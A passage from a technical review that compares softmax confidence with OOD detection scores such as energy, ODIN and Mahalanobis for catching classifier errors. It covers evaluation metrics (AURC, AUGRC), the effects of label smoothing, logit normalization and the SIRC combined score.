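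The identity explains only part of the relationship between accuracy and OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues checked whether detectors seem to improve with accuracy only because there are fewer misclassified images to mistake for OOD ones. Averaged over detectors, the AUROCs for correct and for misclassified images were strongly correlated across the networks. Both rose with accuracy up to about the level of the standard ResNet-50 and then fell slightly. So the way a network is trained affects both the sizes of the two groups and how well its scores separate each group from OOD images.

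### How training on outliers can squeeze familiar images together

Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly on unrelated images, can cause a similar loss in error detection even when MSP remains the score. A detector that gave every ID image a score of 1 and every OOD image a score of 0 would have an OOD AUROC of 100%. Its error AUROC would be 50%, counting ties as half, because correct and wrong answers would get the same score. Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that Outlier Exposure pushes a network in this direction. The method acts much like a two-way test of ID against OOD, which compresses the confidence of correct and wrong answers into a narrower range.

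The same group had looked at this compression a year earlier in *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which tracked the average MSP of correct answers while a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. This average was clearly lower with Outlier Exposure than without it. The error AUROC was also lower throughout training, though the gap was tiny by the end. FPR95 worsened more, rising by almost 9 points.

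AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lower confidence alone can't be the cause. Something must mix up that order, and OpenMix suggests it is a change in the features. With Outlier Exposure, the average distance between images of the same class fell relative to the average distance between classes, so each class formed a relatively tighter cluster. Tight clusters leave more empty space for novel images. But a misclassified bear is still an ID image and lies much closer to the correct images than a novel one does. If the network packs the ape cluster more tightly, a bear that has landed in it becomes harder to tell from the apes, and information about which images were difficult is lost.

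This account is plausible, but the ratio could shrink alongside the loss without causing it. A comparison in the same paper gives more direct evidence about the training target. Instead of training the network to spread its probability evenly on outliers, the researchers added an extra class and trained the network to put all the outliers there. They still scored test images by the largest probability among the original classes. Here are the error AUROCs for ResNet110, in percent.

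| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 90.13 | 84.91 |
| Outliers with even probabilities | 90.02 | 83.81 |
| Outliers in an extra class | 91.15 | 85.53 |

Both kinds of training used outlier pictures from the same collection, so the damage on CIFAR-100 seems to come from how the network was trained to treat them. An extra class lets the network label a picture as an outlier without becoming less confident when it chooses between known classes such as ape and bear. The differences are only 1 to 2 points, and each kind of training produces a new classifier with its own errors, so this comparison is less controlled than one between two scores on the same network.

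## Is the comparison fair, and was it measured properly?

The comparison may seem unfair because researchers designed energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar inputs, not a classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. The result could also depend on the choice of metric, bugs in the code, or settings that favor one task over the other.

### What the detectors were for

Jaeger and colleagues answer that most OOD papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, give catching a classifier's failures as their main purpose. By that standard, the test should measure how well a detector finds the classifier's actual failures rather than inputs labeled as outliers.

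The out-of-distribution label is a poor guide to what a system should reject. Kim and colleagues give the example of a dog breed that was missing from the training data. A classifier of dog breeds needs to reject it because any breed it names will be wrong, but a classifier that only separates dogs from cats doesn't need to, because "dog" is still right.

The objection still holds for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no labels. A factory camera system that flags unusual items on a conveyor belt makes no class predictions, so it has no misclassifications to catch and no MSP to use instead. It is also fair to test only the detection of novel inputs when that is all a researcher claims.

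Jaeger and colleagues use a fairer test of how well a score detects new classes. They leave out the in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong, so how the score ranks those errors doesn't affect the result.

### Is OOD detection a good stand-in for other tests?

Researchers also use OOD detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) checked whether this test is sound by comparing it with a direct measure called regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. Suppose 70% of people label a blurred picture "cat" and 30% label it "dog". The best answer, "cat", is wrong 30% of the time, and a network that answers "dog" is wrong 70% of the time, so the network's regret is 40 percentage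 points.

Measuring regret requires many labels per image. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identified inputs with high regret, and again by how well they detected OOD images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Random variation in training doesn't explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93.

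Ranking the methods by selective prediction, which rejects inputs to reduce the average loss on the rest, gave almost the same order as ranking them by regret, with a correlation of 0.96. Given the other figures, the correlation between the selective prediction and OOD detection rankings could be at most about 0.45 for near-OOD images and 0.32 for far-OOD images, so the two can't have agreed closely.

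These results use log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When Paplhám and colleagues counted wrong labels or used squared errors in the probabilities instead, the regret and OOD rankings agreed somewhat better, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.53. On face photographs with several guesses of each person's age, the correlations were 0.64 for near-OOD images and 0.47 for far-OOD images. The methods included deep ensembles and MC-dropout, so the study is only indirect evidence about energy and ODIN. Still, good OOD detection is a weak predictor of how well a method will do on the other tests.

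### Should the measure include accuracy?

Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC because it leaves out the classifier's accuracy. AURC includes it, so an ensemble can appear better than a single network at detecting mistakes simply because it makes fewer of them.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because AUROC doesn't reflect the accuracy a classifier loses when a method changes it. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 images and its error AUROC is 80%. After retraining, it mislabels 10 more images but gives them the lowest scores. If nothing else changes, the error AUROC rises to about 90%, although the classifier now makes twice as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues chose AURC for the same reason.

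The choice of metric can change which method looks better. ConfidNet, an extra network trained to spot errors, had a higher error AUROC than MC-dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But MC-dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets, at 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

Differences in accuracy can't affect a comparison of post-hoc scores on one fixed classifier, because every score has the same lowest possible AURC. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet110 that Zhu and colleagues trained, this minimum is between 39 and 40 points. The excess AURC above it is 50 points for MSP, 89 for energy and 128 for ODIN.

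AUROC and AURC can still rank two scores differently on the same network. On that ResNet110, energy did better than ReAct by AUROC but slightly worse by AURC (128.7 against 128.0). But MSP beats the other post-hoc scores by both measures on all six CIFAR networks.

### AUGRC, a measure that combines the two

The two measures can disagree about a fixed classifier because AURC gives much more weight to the most confident errors. Suppose a score ranks N images and an error is in position t from the top. That error adds

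(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

to AURC. With 10,000 images, an error at the very top adds about 14 times as much as an error in the middle.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors reversed a comparison. One method had a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better than another, but had a worse AURC. This was mostly because of a few confident errors. Four of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its risk curve. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test data. The heavy penalty makes sense if the system will accept only its most confident answers.

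Traub and colleagues propose a different measure, AUGRC. At each threshold it takes the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, where AURC takes the error rate among accepted inputs only. AUGRC is the average of that share over all coverages. For a classifier with accuracy a, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2,

where AUROC is the error AUROC. The second term is the lowest value that a classifier with this accuracy can reach, and the first is the cost of imperfect ranking. In the example of the retrained classifier, AUGRC rises from 0.023 to 0.036, so it registers the harm that AUROC misses. For a fixed classifier, a is constant, and AUGRC always puts scores in the same order as AUROC.

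The formula also shows how much of a retrained method's poor result comes from lower accuracy. The next table applies it to the average accuracy and AUROC that Zhu and colleagues report for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. The values are multiplied by 1,000, and rounding affects some of the sums.

| Method | Lowest possible AUGRC | Cost of imperfect ranking | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.6 | 29.5 | 65.2 |
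| Outlier Exposure | 41.6 | 33.2 | 74.8 |
| Energy | 35.6 | 45.4 | 81.0 |
| LogitNorm | 40.1 | 41.5 | 81.6 |
| ODIN | 35.6 | 60.8 | 96.4 |

Outlier Exposure is almost 10 points worse than MSP, but about 6 of those points come from its less accurate classifier. Energy is 16 points worse, entirely because of its ranking.

Traub and colleagues then recalculated the results for 13 confidence scores on FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. On five of the six datasets, the new measure changed which scores were in the top three. The comparison included only one of the most common OOD scores, the maximum logit, and it still did poorly under the new measure. The table gives both measures for convolutional networks on ordinary test images, with values multiplied by 1,000 and lower values being better.

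| Dataset | AURC, MSP | AURC, maximum logit | AUGRC, MSP | AUGRC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 62.3 | 90.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 8.19 | 11.7 | 6.86 | 9.28 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 10.1 | 8.13 | 8.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 87.6 | 54.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 6.38 | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 5.49 | 3.44 | 3.97 |

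The tie on CAMELYON isn't surprising, because the dataset has only two classes. If the two logits are always opposites, such as 3 and −3, MSP and the maximum logit rank every image in the same order. On CIFAR-100, the AUGRC figures come from one network trained with dropout and one without, so a difference in accuracy between the networks may explain part of that gap.

MSP wasn't the best score overall, though no other score beat it consistently. On CIFAR-10 it came twelfth out of 13 by either measure, and the maximum logit came last. Averaging MSP over several MC-dropout passes improved it in most settings. One OOD method, which trains the network to produce an extra confidence output, also beat MSP on CIFAR-10, with an AUGRC of 4.57 against 4.93, but it did worse on the other five datasets.

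### When rounding turns MSP into 1

MSP has a numerical weakness that energy and the maximum logit don't share. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. If only one rival class matters, this happens when the top logit leads by about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. In 32-bit arithmetic, an image with a lead of 18 and one with a lead of 25 therefore get the same MSP, even though their logits still differ.

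Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when MSP's results dropped after they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. They then found that 32 bits, the usual setting, could also be too few. The table shows MSP's error AUROC, in percent, for transformers on four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.76% | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
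| BREEDS | 97.92% | 72.65 | 88.88 | 94.35 |
| SVHN | 97.30% | 68.75 | 83.55 | 88.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.62% | 79.29 | 90.10 | 90.29 |

On CIFAR-10, 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors for 82% of the images. Rounding affects very accurate and confident networks most because they produce the largest leads. The convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was less confident, and its AUROC was 93.73% in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

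This rounding error can reverse a comparison. On BREEDS, the transformer's maximum logit had an AURC of 3.49. MSP's was 4.56 in 32-bit arithmetic, which would have made it look worse than the maximum logit, but 1.89 in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding usually makes MSP look worse than it is, so it is unlikely to explain MSP's lead elsewhere. It could explain some of MSP's losses on very confident networks.

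Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Dividing by a temperature can slightly change the order of the scores when there are more than two classes. Another option, which follows from the formula for MSP, is to rank inputs by the sum of exp(−(z_max − z_k)) over the rival classes, with the smallest sum as the most confident. This gives the same order as exact MSP and avoids adding a tiny number to 1.

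Tied scores also exposed faults in earlier code for AURC. One program treated tied images as if they were ordered, which added noise. Another didn't give the risk-coverage curve a proper end point, which favored scores with many ties at the top and could make a rounded MSP look better than it should. Jaeger and colleagues corrected both faults in their own version.

### Who tested which scores, and with what settings?

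No single benchmark covers all the common OOD scores. The table shows which of them five studies tested at ranking errors.

| Study | Energy | ODIN | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Other feature-based OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | fine-tuned on outliers | yes | no | no | ReAct |
| Jaeger and colleagues | no | no | yes | on a transformer only | none |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | no | no | no | no | DUQ |
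| Zhu and colleagues (2024) | yes | yes | yes | no | ReAct |
| Traub and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | none |

The evidence is more limited than five studies might suggest. Traub and colleagues reused the FD-Shifts experiments of Jaeger and colleagues, so the two studies' results for the maximum logit are not independent. Of the five, only Zhu and colleagues tested energy on normally trained networks. Xia and Bouganis add results for energy on ImageNet-200 and also tested ViM, GradNorm and the feature norm, which none of the five covers.

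Mahalanobis distance has the least support on ordinary test images. In FD-Shifts, its AURC on the transformer was higher (worse) than MSP's on all six datasets, including 21.4 against 14.2 on CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each score to minimize AURC on validation images, so Mahalanobis distance did worse even with a network selected for error detection. But the two scores used different networks, and differences in the networks' accuracy may explain part of the gap.

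In other studies, the settings did favor OOD detection. Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN only for OOD detection, trying temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and pixel nudges from 0 to 0.2. ODIN with a temperature of 1 and no nudge is identical to MSP, so if they had chosen the settings that ranked errors best on validation images, ODIN could not have done worse than MSP on those images. Instead they chose a temperature of 10 on both benchmarks and added a nudge of 0.002 on CIFAR-40.

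ODIN's poor results on errors are therefore partly due to how researchers tune it. Tuning it for errors would be fairer in one sense, but might undo the changes that help it detect novel inputs. Tuning doesn't explain the poor results of energy and the maximum logit, which have nothing to tune in their standard form. It also explains little of ReAct's poor results, because with a high enough cap, ReAct leaves the features unchanged and becomes the energy score, which also ranks errors worse than MSP.

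## For which classifiers does another score find errors better than softmax?

MSP isn't the best error detector for every classifier. EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, labels ImageNet photographs very accurately, but its MSP has an error AUROC of only 77%. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, raised this to 87% with a different calculation on the same logits. The new score noticeably improved error detection for 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested.

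The raw maximum logit reached only 63% on EfficientNet-V2-XL, so this result does not favor OOD scores. The likely cause is the way such networks are trained, and the leading candidate is a common technique called label smoothing.

### How label smoothing disturbs the ranking

In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing moves a small part of the target to the other classes. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target for class k is

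(1 − α) × y_k + α/K,

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. Engineers like the technique because it is simple and often improves accuracy.

In the 2024 tests by Zhu and colleagues, label smoothing lowered MSP's error AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 from 90.13% to 81.41%. Energy scored 84.72% on the normally trained network, so replacing MSP with energy would have done less damage than label smoothing did. Label smoothing lowered MSP's AUROC by about 10 points on each of the other two CIFAR-10 networks, but by 0.7 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures with blended labels, lowered it by 2 to 4 points on the CIFAR-10 networks while making all three more accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

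In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found the effect beyond small images, on ImageNet, street scenes, customer data and film reviews. They used 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding isn't the cause. On ImageNet, their smoothed networks had to reject almost every image to get the error rate among accepted answers down to 1%. In one street scene, a normal network and a smoothed one both mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but the smoothed network was much more confident.

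Xia and colleagues trace the damage to inputs that the network fits badly. A network that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would rank its answers the same way as without smoothing, because smoothing keeps the ideal probabilities in the same order. If a picture has a higher true chance of showing a bear, it also has a higher smoothed target for "bear".

During training, each logit moves according to the gap between its target and the network's current probability. Label smoothing changes the target, which adds an extra downward push on the top logit:

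- α × (1 − 1/K) if the network's answer is right
- −α/K if the answer is wrong

With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing's push on the top logit is 0.09 downward for a right answer and 0.01 upward for a wrong one, which brings the MSPs of right and wrong answers closer together.

On ImageNet test images, as expected, a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing tended to have higher top logits for its errors than for correct answers with the same MSP, while a normally trained ResNet-50 showed little difference. The explanation is still incomplete, because networks often label nearly all their training images correctly by the end of training, which leaves few errors to escape the downward push on the top logit. The effect may build up earlier in training, or come from images that could reasonably have more than one label.

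Xia and colleagues also tested their networks on inputs they expected the networks to fit less well. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the tenth of predictions with the highest confidence. The normal ResNet-50 made 168 errors among the accepted images, while a network with α = 0.1 made 470 and one with α = 0.3 made 905. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

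### Repairing the score without retraining

Cattelan and Silva's repair is called logit normalization. It subtracts the mean from every logit, divides by the overall size of the logits, and takes the largest result:

score = (z_max − z_mean) / (|z₁ − z_mean|^p + … + |z_K − z_mean|^p)^(1/p).

A larger p gives the biggest logits more influence over the measure of size. Cattelan and Silva choose p by trying a few whole numbers on labelled images that the network didn't train on and keeping the one with the lowest AURC. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 images were enough to get close to the best result.

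This invented example illustrates what normalization changes. A classifier with 1,000 classes scores two pictures. For the clear picture, the top logit is 8.5 and the rest are zero. For the doubtful picture, two similar classes have logits of 12 and 10, and the rest are zero.

| Score | Clear picture | Doubtful picture | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.83 | 0.88 | doubtful |
| Maximum logit | 8.5 | 12 | doubtful |
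| Energy | 8.69 | 12.13 | doubtful |
| Top logit minus runner-up | 8.5 | 2 | clear |
| Normalized maximum logit, p = 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | clear |

The clear picture's MSP is low because 999 unlikely classes each take a probability of about 0.00017, which adds up to 0.17. In the doubtful picture, a single rival class has a probability of 0.12. MSP depends only on the total probability of the other classes, so it is the same whether that total belongs to one strong rival or is spread over hundreds of negligible ones.

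Normalization removes most of this background. The softmax turns a logit of zero into a small positive weight, and hundreds of small weights add up. In the normalized score, a logit near the mean contributes almost nothing. In Cattelan and Silva's EfficientNet-B3 example, the classes ranked 100th or lower together had twice the runner-up's weight in the MSP formula before normalization, and about 2% of the runner-up's weight after it.

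Label smoothing encourages this kind of background because its target gives every wrong class a small share of the probability. It also holds down the top logits of right answers, which leaves more probability for the background and lowers softmax confidence on clear pictures in particular.

When two predictions have the same MSP, energy gives the better score to the one with the higher top logit, while the normalized score is usually better for the other. In a smoothed network, the prediction with the higher top logit is more likely to be an error. Normalization doesn't measure novelty. Doubling every logit leaves the normalized score unchanged, and tuning uses only whether the classifier's answers on ID images are right or wrong.

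### Which ImageNet classifiers gained?

The next table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL, which Cattelan and Silva picked for its poor MSP ranking, with VGG16, an older and less accurate network. It gives error AUROC in percent.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| Entropy | 68.9 | 85.6 |
| Maximum logit | 63.5 | 78.8 |
| MSP with a tuned temperature | 86.1 | 86.6 |
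| Top logit minus runner-up | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 87.4 | 85.5 |

With MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%, however many images it rejected. With the normalized logit, its error rate fell to 2% while it still classified 55% of the images.

The top class's lead over the runner-up gives most of the improvement and needs no tuning. A tuned temperature does nearly as well, and the useful temperatures were generally below 1. Dividing the logits by such a small number widens the gaps between them, so the score depends less on unlikely classes and more on close competitors. ODIN's temperature of 1,000 has the opposite effect. When Cattelan and Silva tuned the temperature to improve the probabilities instead of the AURC, the network's AUROC rose only to 81.1%.

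AURC was rescaled to compare all 84 networks, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Normalization lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's score from 0.44 to 0.17. The average gain was about 0.07, counting the 26 networks without a noticeable gain as zero. Keeping MSP is sensible for those 26, and a check on labelled images shows when to do so. The raw maximum logit did not beat MSP by even 0.01 on any of the 84 networks.

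Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained most from normalization tended to have less extreme MSPs, although they had expected it to help overconfident networks. They suspected that label smoothing and mixup were responsible but didn't test this. Xia and colleagues then trained networks that differed only in the amount of label smoothing. With normalization, errors were almost as easy to detect in the smoothed networks as in the unsmoothed ones, for which normalization made little difference.

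Xia and colleagues also looked up how other researchers had trained the ImageNet networks that rank errors poorly. The published code for EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt includes label smoothing. Galil and colleagues had listed some of the best error-ranking transformers as trained with smoothing, which appeared to contradict the link between smoothing and poor ranking, but Xia and colleagues found no sign of smoothing in the original papers and code.

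The 2026 comparisons used networks from the DeiT, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet families. If those networks were trained with smoothed labels, the reported MSP results may understate how well their logits could detect errors. Smoothing wouldn't favor energy, though, because it harms energy as well. In tests by Xia and colleagues, energy ranked errors much worse than MSP both with and without smoothing.

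The repair also works after some changes in the images. Cattelan and Silva tuned a ResNet-50's score on clean photographs, then tested it on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. At the second of five levels of damage, the network could keep its original accuracy of 81% on 59% of the images using the normalized logit, compared with 52% using MSP.

Not every form of logit normalization helps, though. LogitNorm, which normalizes during training with p fixed at 2, made error detection worse. When logits were normalized after training instead, fixing p at 2 cut the average gain on the 84 networks from about 0.07 to 0.015.

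### Does a novelty score ever win on text?

A novelty score clearly beats MSP here only if it ranks the same network's ordinary errors better, so energy's success on far new classes doesn't count. Mahalanobis distance may do this for text classifiers. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) studied error detection in these classifiers. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) included Mahalanobis distance among its uncertainty measures for text, but described its strength as finding OOD inputs.

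The more promising candidates combine distance with MSP. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes HUQ, which ranks familiar texts by MSP and switches to another measure for unfamiliar ones. The paper cites earlier work in which HUQ did best on ambiguous tasks, and suggests that medical diagnosis is one of these. Better results from HUQ would mean that distance adds useful information to MSP, but not that it could replace MSP, because HUQ still relies on MSP for the familiar texts, where ordinary errors occur.

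Plain softmax is also a good choice for text when computing time matters. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared it with MC-dropout, which isn't a novelty score and needs several passes through the network. MC-dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but a single softmax pass was competitive, sometimes better, and needed much less computation.

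Vision-language models may behave differently again. They can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, so their logits measure how well the picture matches each description. Xia and colleagues didn't test any of these models, and we can't tell from their results or from those for text classifiers whether normalization would help. Comparing the scores on labelled pictures before choosing one would show which finds a given model's errors best.

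### Training a network whose MSP works better

Engineers who can retrain a network can instead keep MSP and improve the probabilities behind it. Kim and colleagues did this by averaging five networks in a deep ensemble. Zhu and colleagues used a single network and looked for flat minima, weight settings where small changes hardly raise the loss.

They tried two existing methods. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several stages of training. The table gives MSP's error AUROC in percent.

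| Training | ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.13 | 84.91 | 93.14 | 88.50 |
| SAM | 94.15 | 86.08 | 94.52 | 88.62 |
| SWA | 93.77 | 86.72 | 95.63 | 89.69 |
| Both | 94.07 | 87.38 | 95.71 | 89.91 |

Including the label-smoothing result, MSP's error AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 ranged from 81% to 94% depending on the training method alone. That range is wider than the gap between MSP and any OOD score on the normally trained network.

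The gain on that network came almost entirely from better ranking. Using both methods raised its accuracy only from 94.30% to 94.36%, but cut its excess AURC from 7.9 to 3.7. On CIFAR-100, the same network's AURC fell by 22 points, about 7 from making fewer mistakes and 15 from ranking them better. Gains were smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where AUROC rose by 0.4 points for a ResNet-18 and 1.5 for a ResNet-50.

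Zhu and colleagues first proposed the idea in their study of calibration. They reasoned that if small changes to the weights don't turn right answers into wrong ones, the right answers must score well above the alternatives. They later noticed that MSP's error AUROC can fall near the end of normal training while accuracy is still rising, and hoped that flat minima would prevent this. They also give a mathematical argument, based on a known upper limit on a network's expected error that is tighter when the minimum is flatter. But that limit applies to how many errors a network makes, not to how well its confidence separates them from right answers, so the evidence for flat minima is mainly experimental.

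## What should a system do when it must reject both errors and novel inputs?

Such a system should usually keep MSP and add a second score that affects the decision only when an input's features look unusual. Replacing MSP with an OOD score such as energy can also help, but only if novel inputs are common or harmful enough to outweigh the extra errors the system then accepts.

### What a mixed stream costs

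Xia and Bouganis describe a stream of inputs in which a share π is ID and the rest is OOD. Accepting a correct answer costs nothing, accepting an error costs β, and accepting an OOD input costs 1 − β, where β lies between 0 and 1. Let e be the classifier's error rate on ID inputs, and let A_right, A_wrong and A_OOD be the shares of the three groups that the system accepts. The selective risk is the average loss per accepted input:

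risk = [β π e A_wrong + (1 − β)(1 − π) A_OOD] / [π(1 − e) A_right + π e A_wrong + (1 − π) A_OOD].

We can apply this formula to the ResNet-50 that Xia and Bouganis trained on ImageNet-200, which mislabels 19% of ID images. When each score's threshold is set to accept 95% of the model's correct answers, MSP accepts 52.1% of the errors and, averaged over nine OOD sets, 43.3% of the OOD images. Energy accepts 69.8% of the errors and 35.3% of the OOD images. The table shows how many errors and OOD images each score would accept at these rates in a stream of 10,000 inputs.

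| OOD share | Wrongly accepted with MSP | Wrongly accepted with energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 991 | 1,327 |
| 10% | 1,324 | 1,547 |
| 30% | 1,991 | 1,988 |
| 50% | 2,658 | 2,429 |

MSP and energy accept the same number of correct answers, so if accepting a misclassified input is as bad as accepting an OOD one, the score that accepts fewer of these inputs in total has the lower risk. MSP is better until just under 30% of the stream is OOD, and energy is better above that.

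The crossover depends on how heavily each mistake is penalized. If accepting an OOD image is penalized three times as heavily as accepting an error, the total losses are equal when about 12% of the stream is OOD. If accepting an error is penalized three times as heavily, they are equal at about 56%. Under selective risk, these crossovers are at 10% and 83%, because selective risk divides the loss by the number of accepted inputs. A score that accepts more of the mistakes with the lighter penalty spreads its loss over more inputs, which lowers its average loss.

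The OOD share at which energy overtakes MSP depends just as much on what the OOD images show. If accepted errors and accepted OOD images count equally, that share is 12% when the OOD images are all tissue slides and 69% when they are all plants and animals from iNaturalist. When they come from ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, energy never overtakes MSP, because it accepts more of those images and more of the errors than MSP does.

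An engineer can decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake but can't choose what share of inputs will be OOD, and may have little idea what that share will be. A score that does well at any share would be safer.

### How SIRC combines two scores

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, for this purpose. It starts from a softmax score, S₁, and adds a feature score, S₂, such as the feature norm or minus the residual, so that a low value suggests an OOD input. With MSP as the first score, the combined confidence is

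C = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

The first factor, 1 − MSP, measures the network's uncertainty about its prediction. The second scales this uncertainty by an amount that depends on the features. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average feature score of ID images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation, so choosing these settings requires no OOD images.

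The next table works out what these settings do if the system accepts every input whose C is at least −0.2.

| Feature score | Doubt multiplied by | MSP needed for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Average for ID images | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 standard deviations below | 3.72 | 0.95 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 8.39 | 0.98 |

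The system would accept a meerkat picture that gets an MSP of 0.96 from the ape-and-bear classifier if the picture's features were ordinary, and reject it if they were five standard deviations below average.

When MSP is plotted on the horizontal axis and the feature score on the vertical axis, the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is an S-shaped curve. Where the feature score is average or higher, the curve is almost vertical, so the decision depends almost entirely on MSP. As the feature score falls, the curve bends towards higher values of MSP. A weighted sum, which ViM uses to combine energy with the residual, has a straight, slanted boundary. The feature score then affects the ranking of familiar pictures too, although it carries almost no information about which of them the classifier got wrong.

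### Did SIRC keep MSP's ability to find errors?

Across three kinds of network, SIRC's error AUROC never fell 0.2 points or more below that of the softmax score it started from. On the ResNet-50, it was 90.43% with the residual and 90.34% with the feature norm, compared with 90.41% for MSP alone. The table shows the percentage of each group that the ResNet-50 accepts at the FPR95 threshold, so lower is better.

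| Inputs to reject | MSP | SIRC with residual | SIRC with feature norm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 52.1 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Similar ImageNet classes | 59.7 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| iNaturalist | 33.2 | 33.6 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 19.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| Tissue slides | 30.3 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 5.0 |
| Noise | 56.8 | 11.0 | 49.6 | 29.1 |
| Mean of nine OOD sets | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.3 | 35.3 |

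SIRC with the residual rejects about as many OOD images on average as energy does, and it keeps MSP's ability to find errors. In the stream of 10,000 inputs, with all mistakes counted equally, it would wrongly accept 1,241 inputs if 10% were OOD and 2,244 if 50% were, fewer than MSP or energy at either share.

The gain varies widely across the OOD sets. SIRC with the residual improved on MSP for six of the nine sets and did slightly worse on the other three. Noise and textures account for 84% of the total gain, and the average improvement on the remaining seven sets was 1.7 points. SIRC with the feature norm gave a smaller but more even gain. Energy is still far better than either version of SIRC at rejecting tissue slides.

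These results support the explanation that OOD scores miss errors because they discard information in the softmax. ViM uses the same residual as SIRC but adds it to energy, and its error AUROC is almost 10 points lower. Energy alone accounts for most of that gap, so using the features did little to worsen error detection. The test is partly circular because SIRC follows MSP almost exactly for inputs with ordinary features, so it could hardly have done much worse than MSP at detecting errors. The more informative result is that a system can reject many more OOD images while keeping MSP's ranking of familiar ones.

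SIRC also works fairly well when its second score is poor. When the OOD images were colonoscopy frames, the residual detected them worse than chance, but combining it with MSP in SIRC raised the share of frames accepted by less than a percentage point. ViM, which combines the residual with energy, accepted 30 percentage points more of the frames than energy alone did.

*Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) extends SIRC to use several feature scores at once, because no single one helped on every OOD set. None of the feature scores tried gave more than a little gain on similar ImageNet classes. These classes can be as alike as crickets and grasshoppers, and softmax scores seem to be the best of these scores for distinguishing them. SIRC also isn't meant to improve error detection, so if a network's MSP ranks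 errors badly, that must first be fixed another way.

### How well does it hold up elsewhere?

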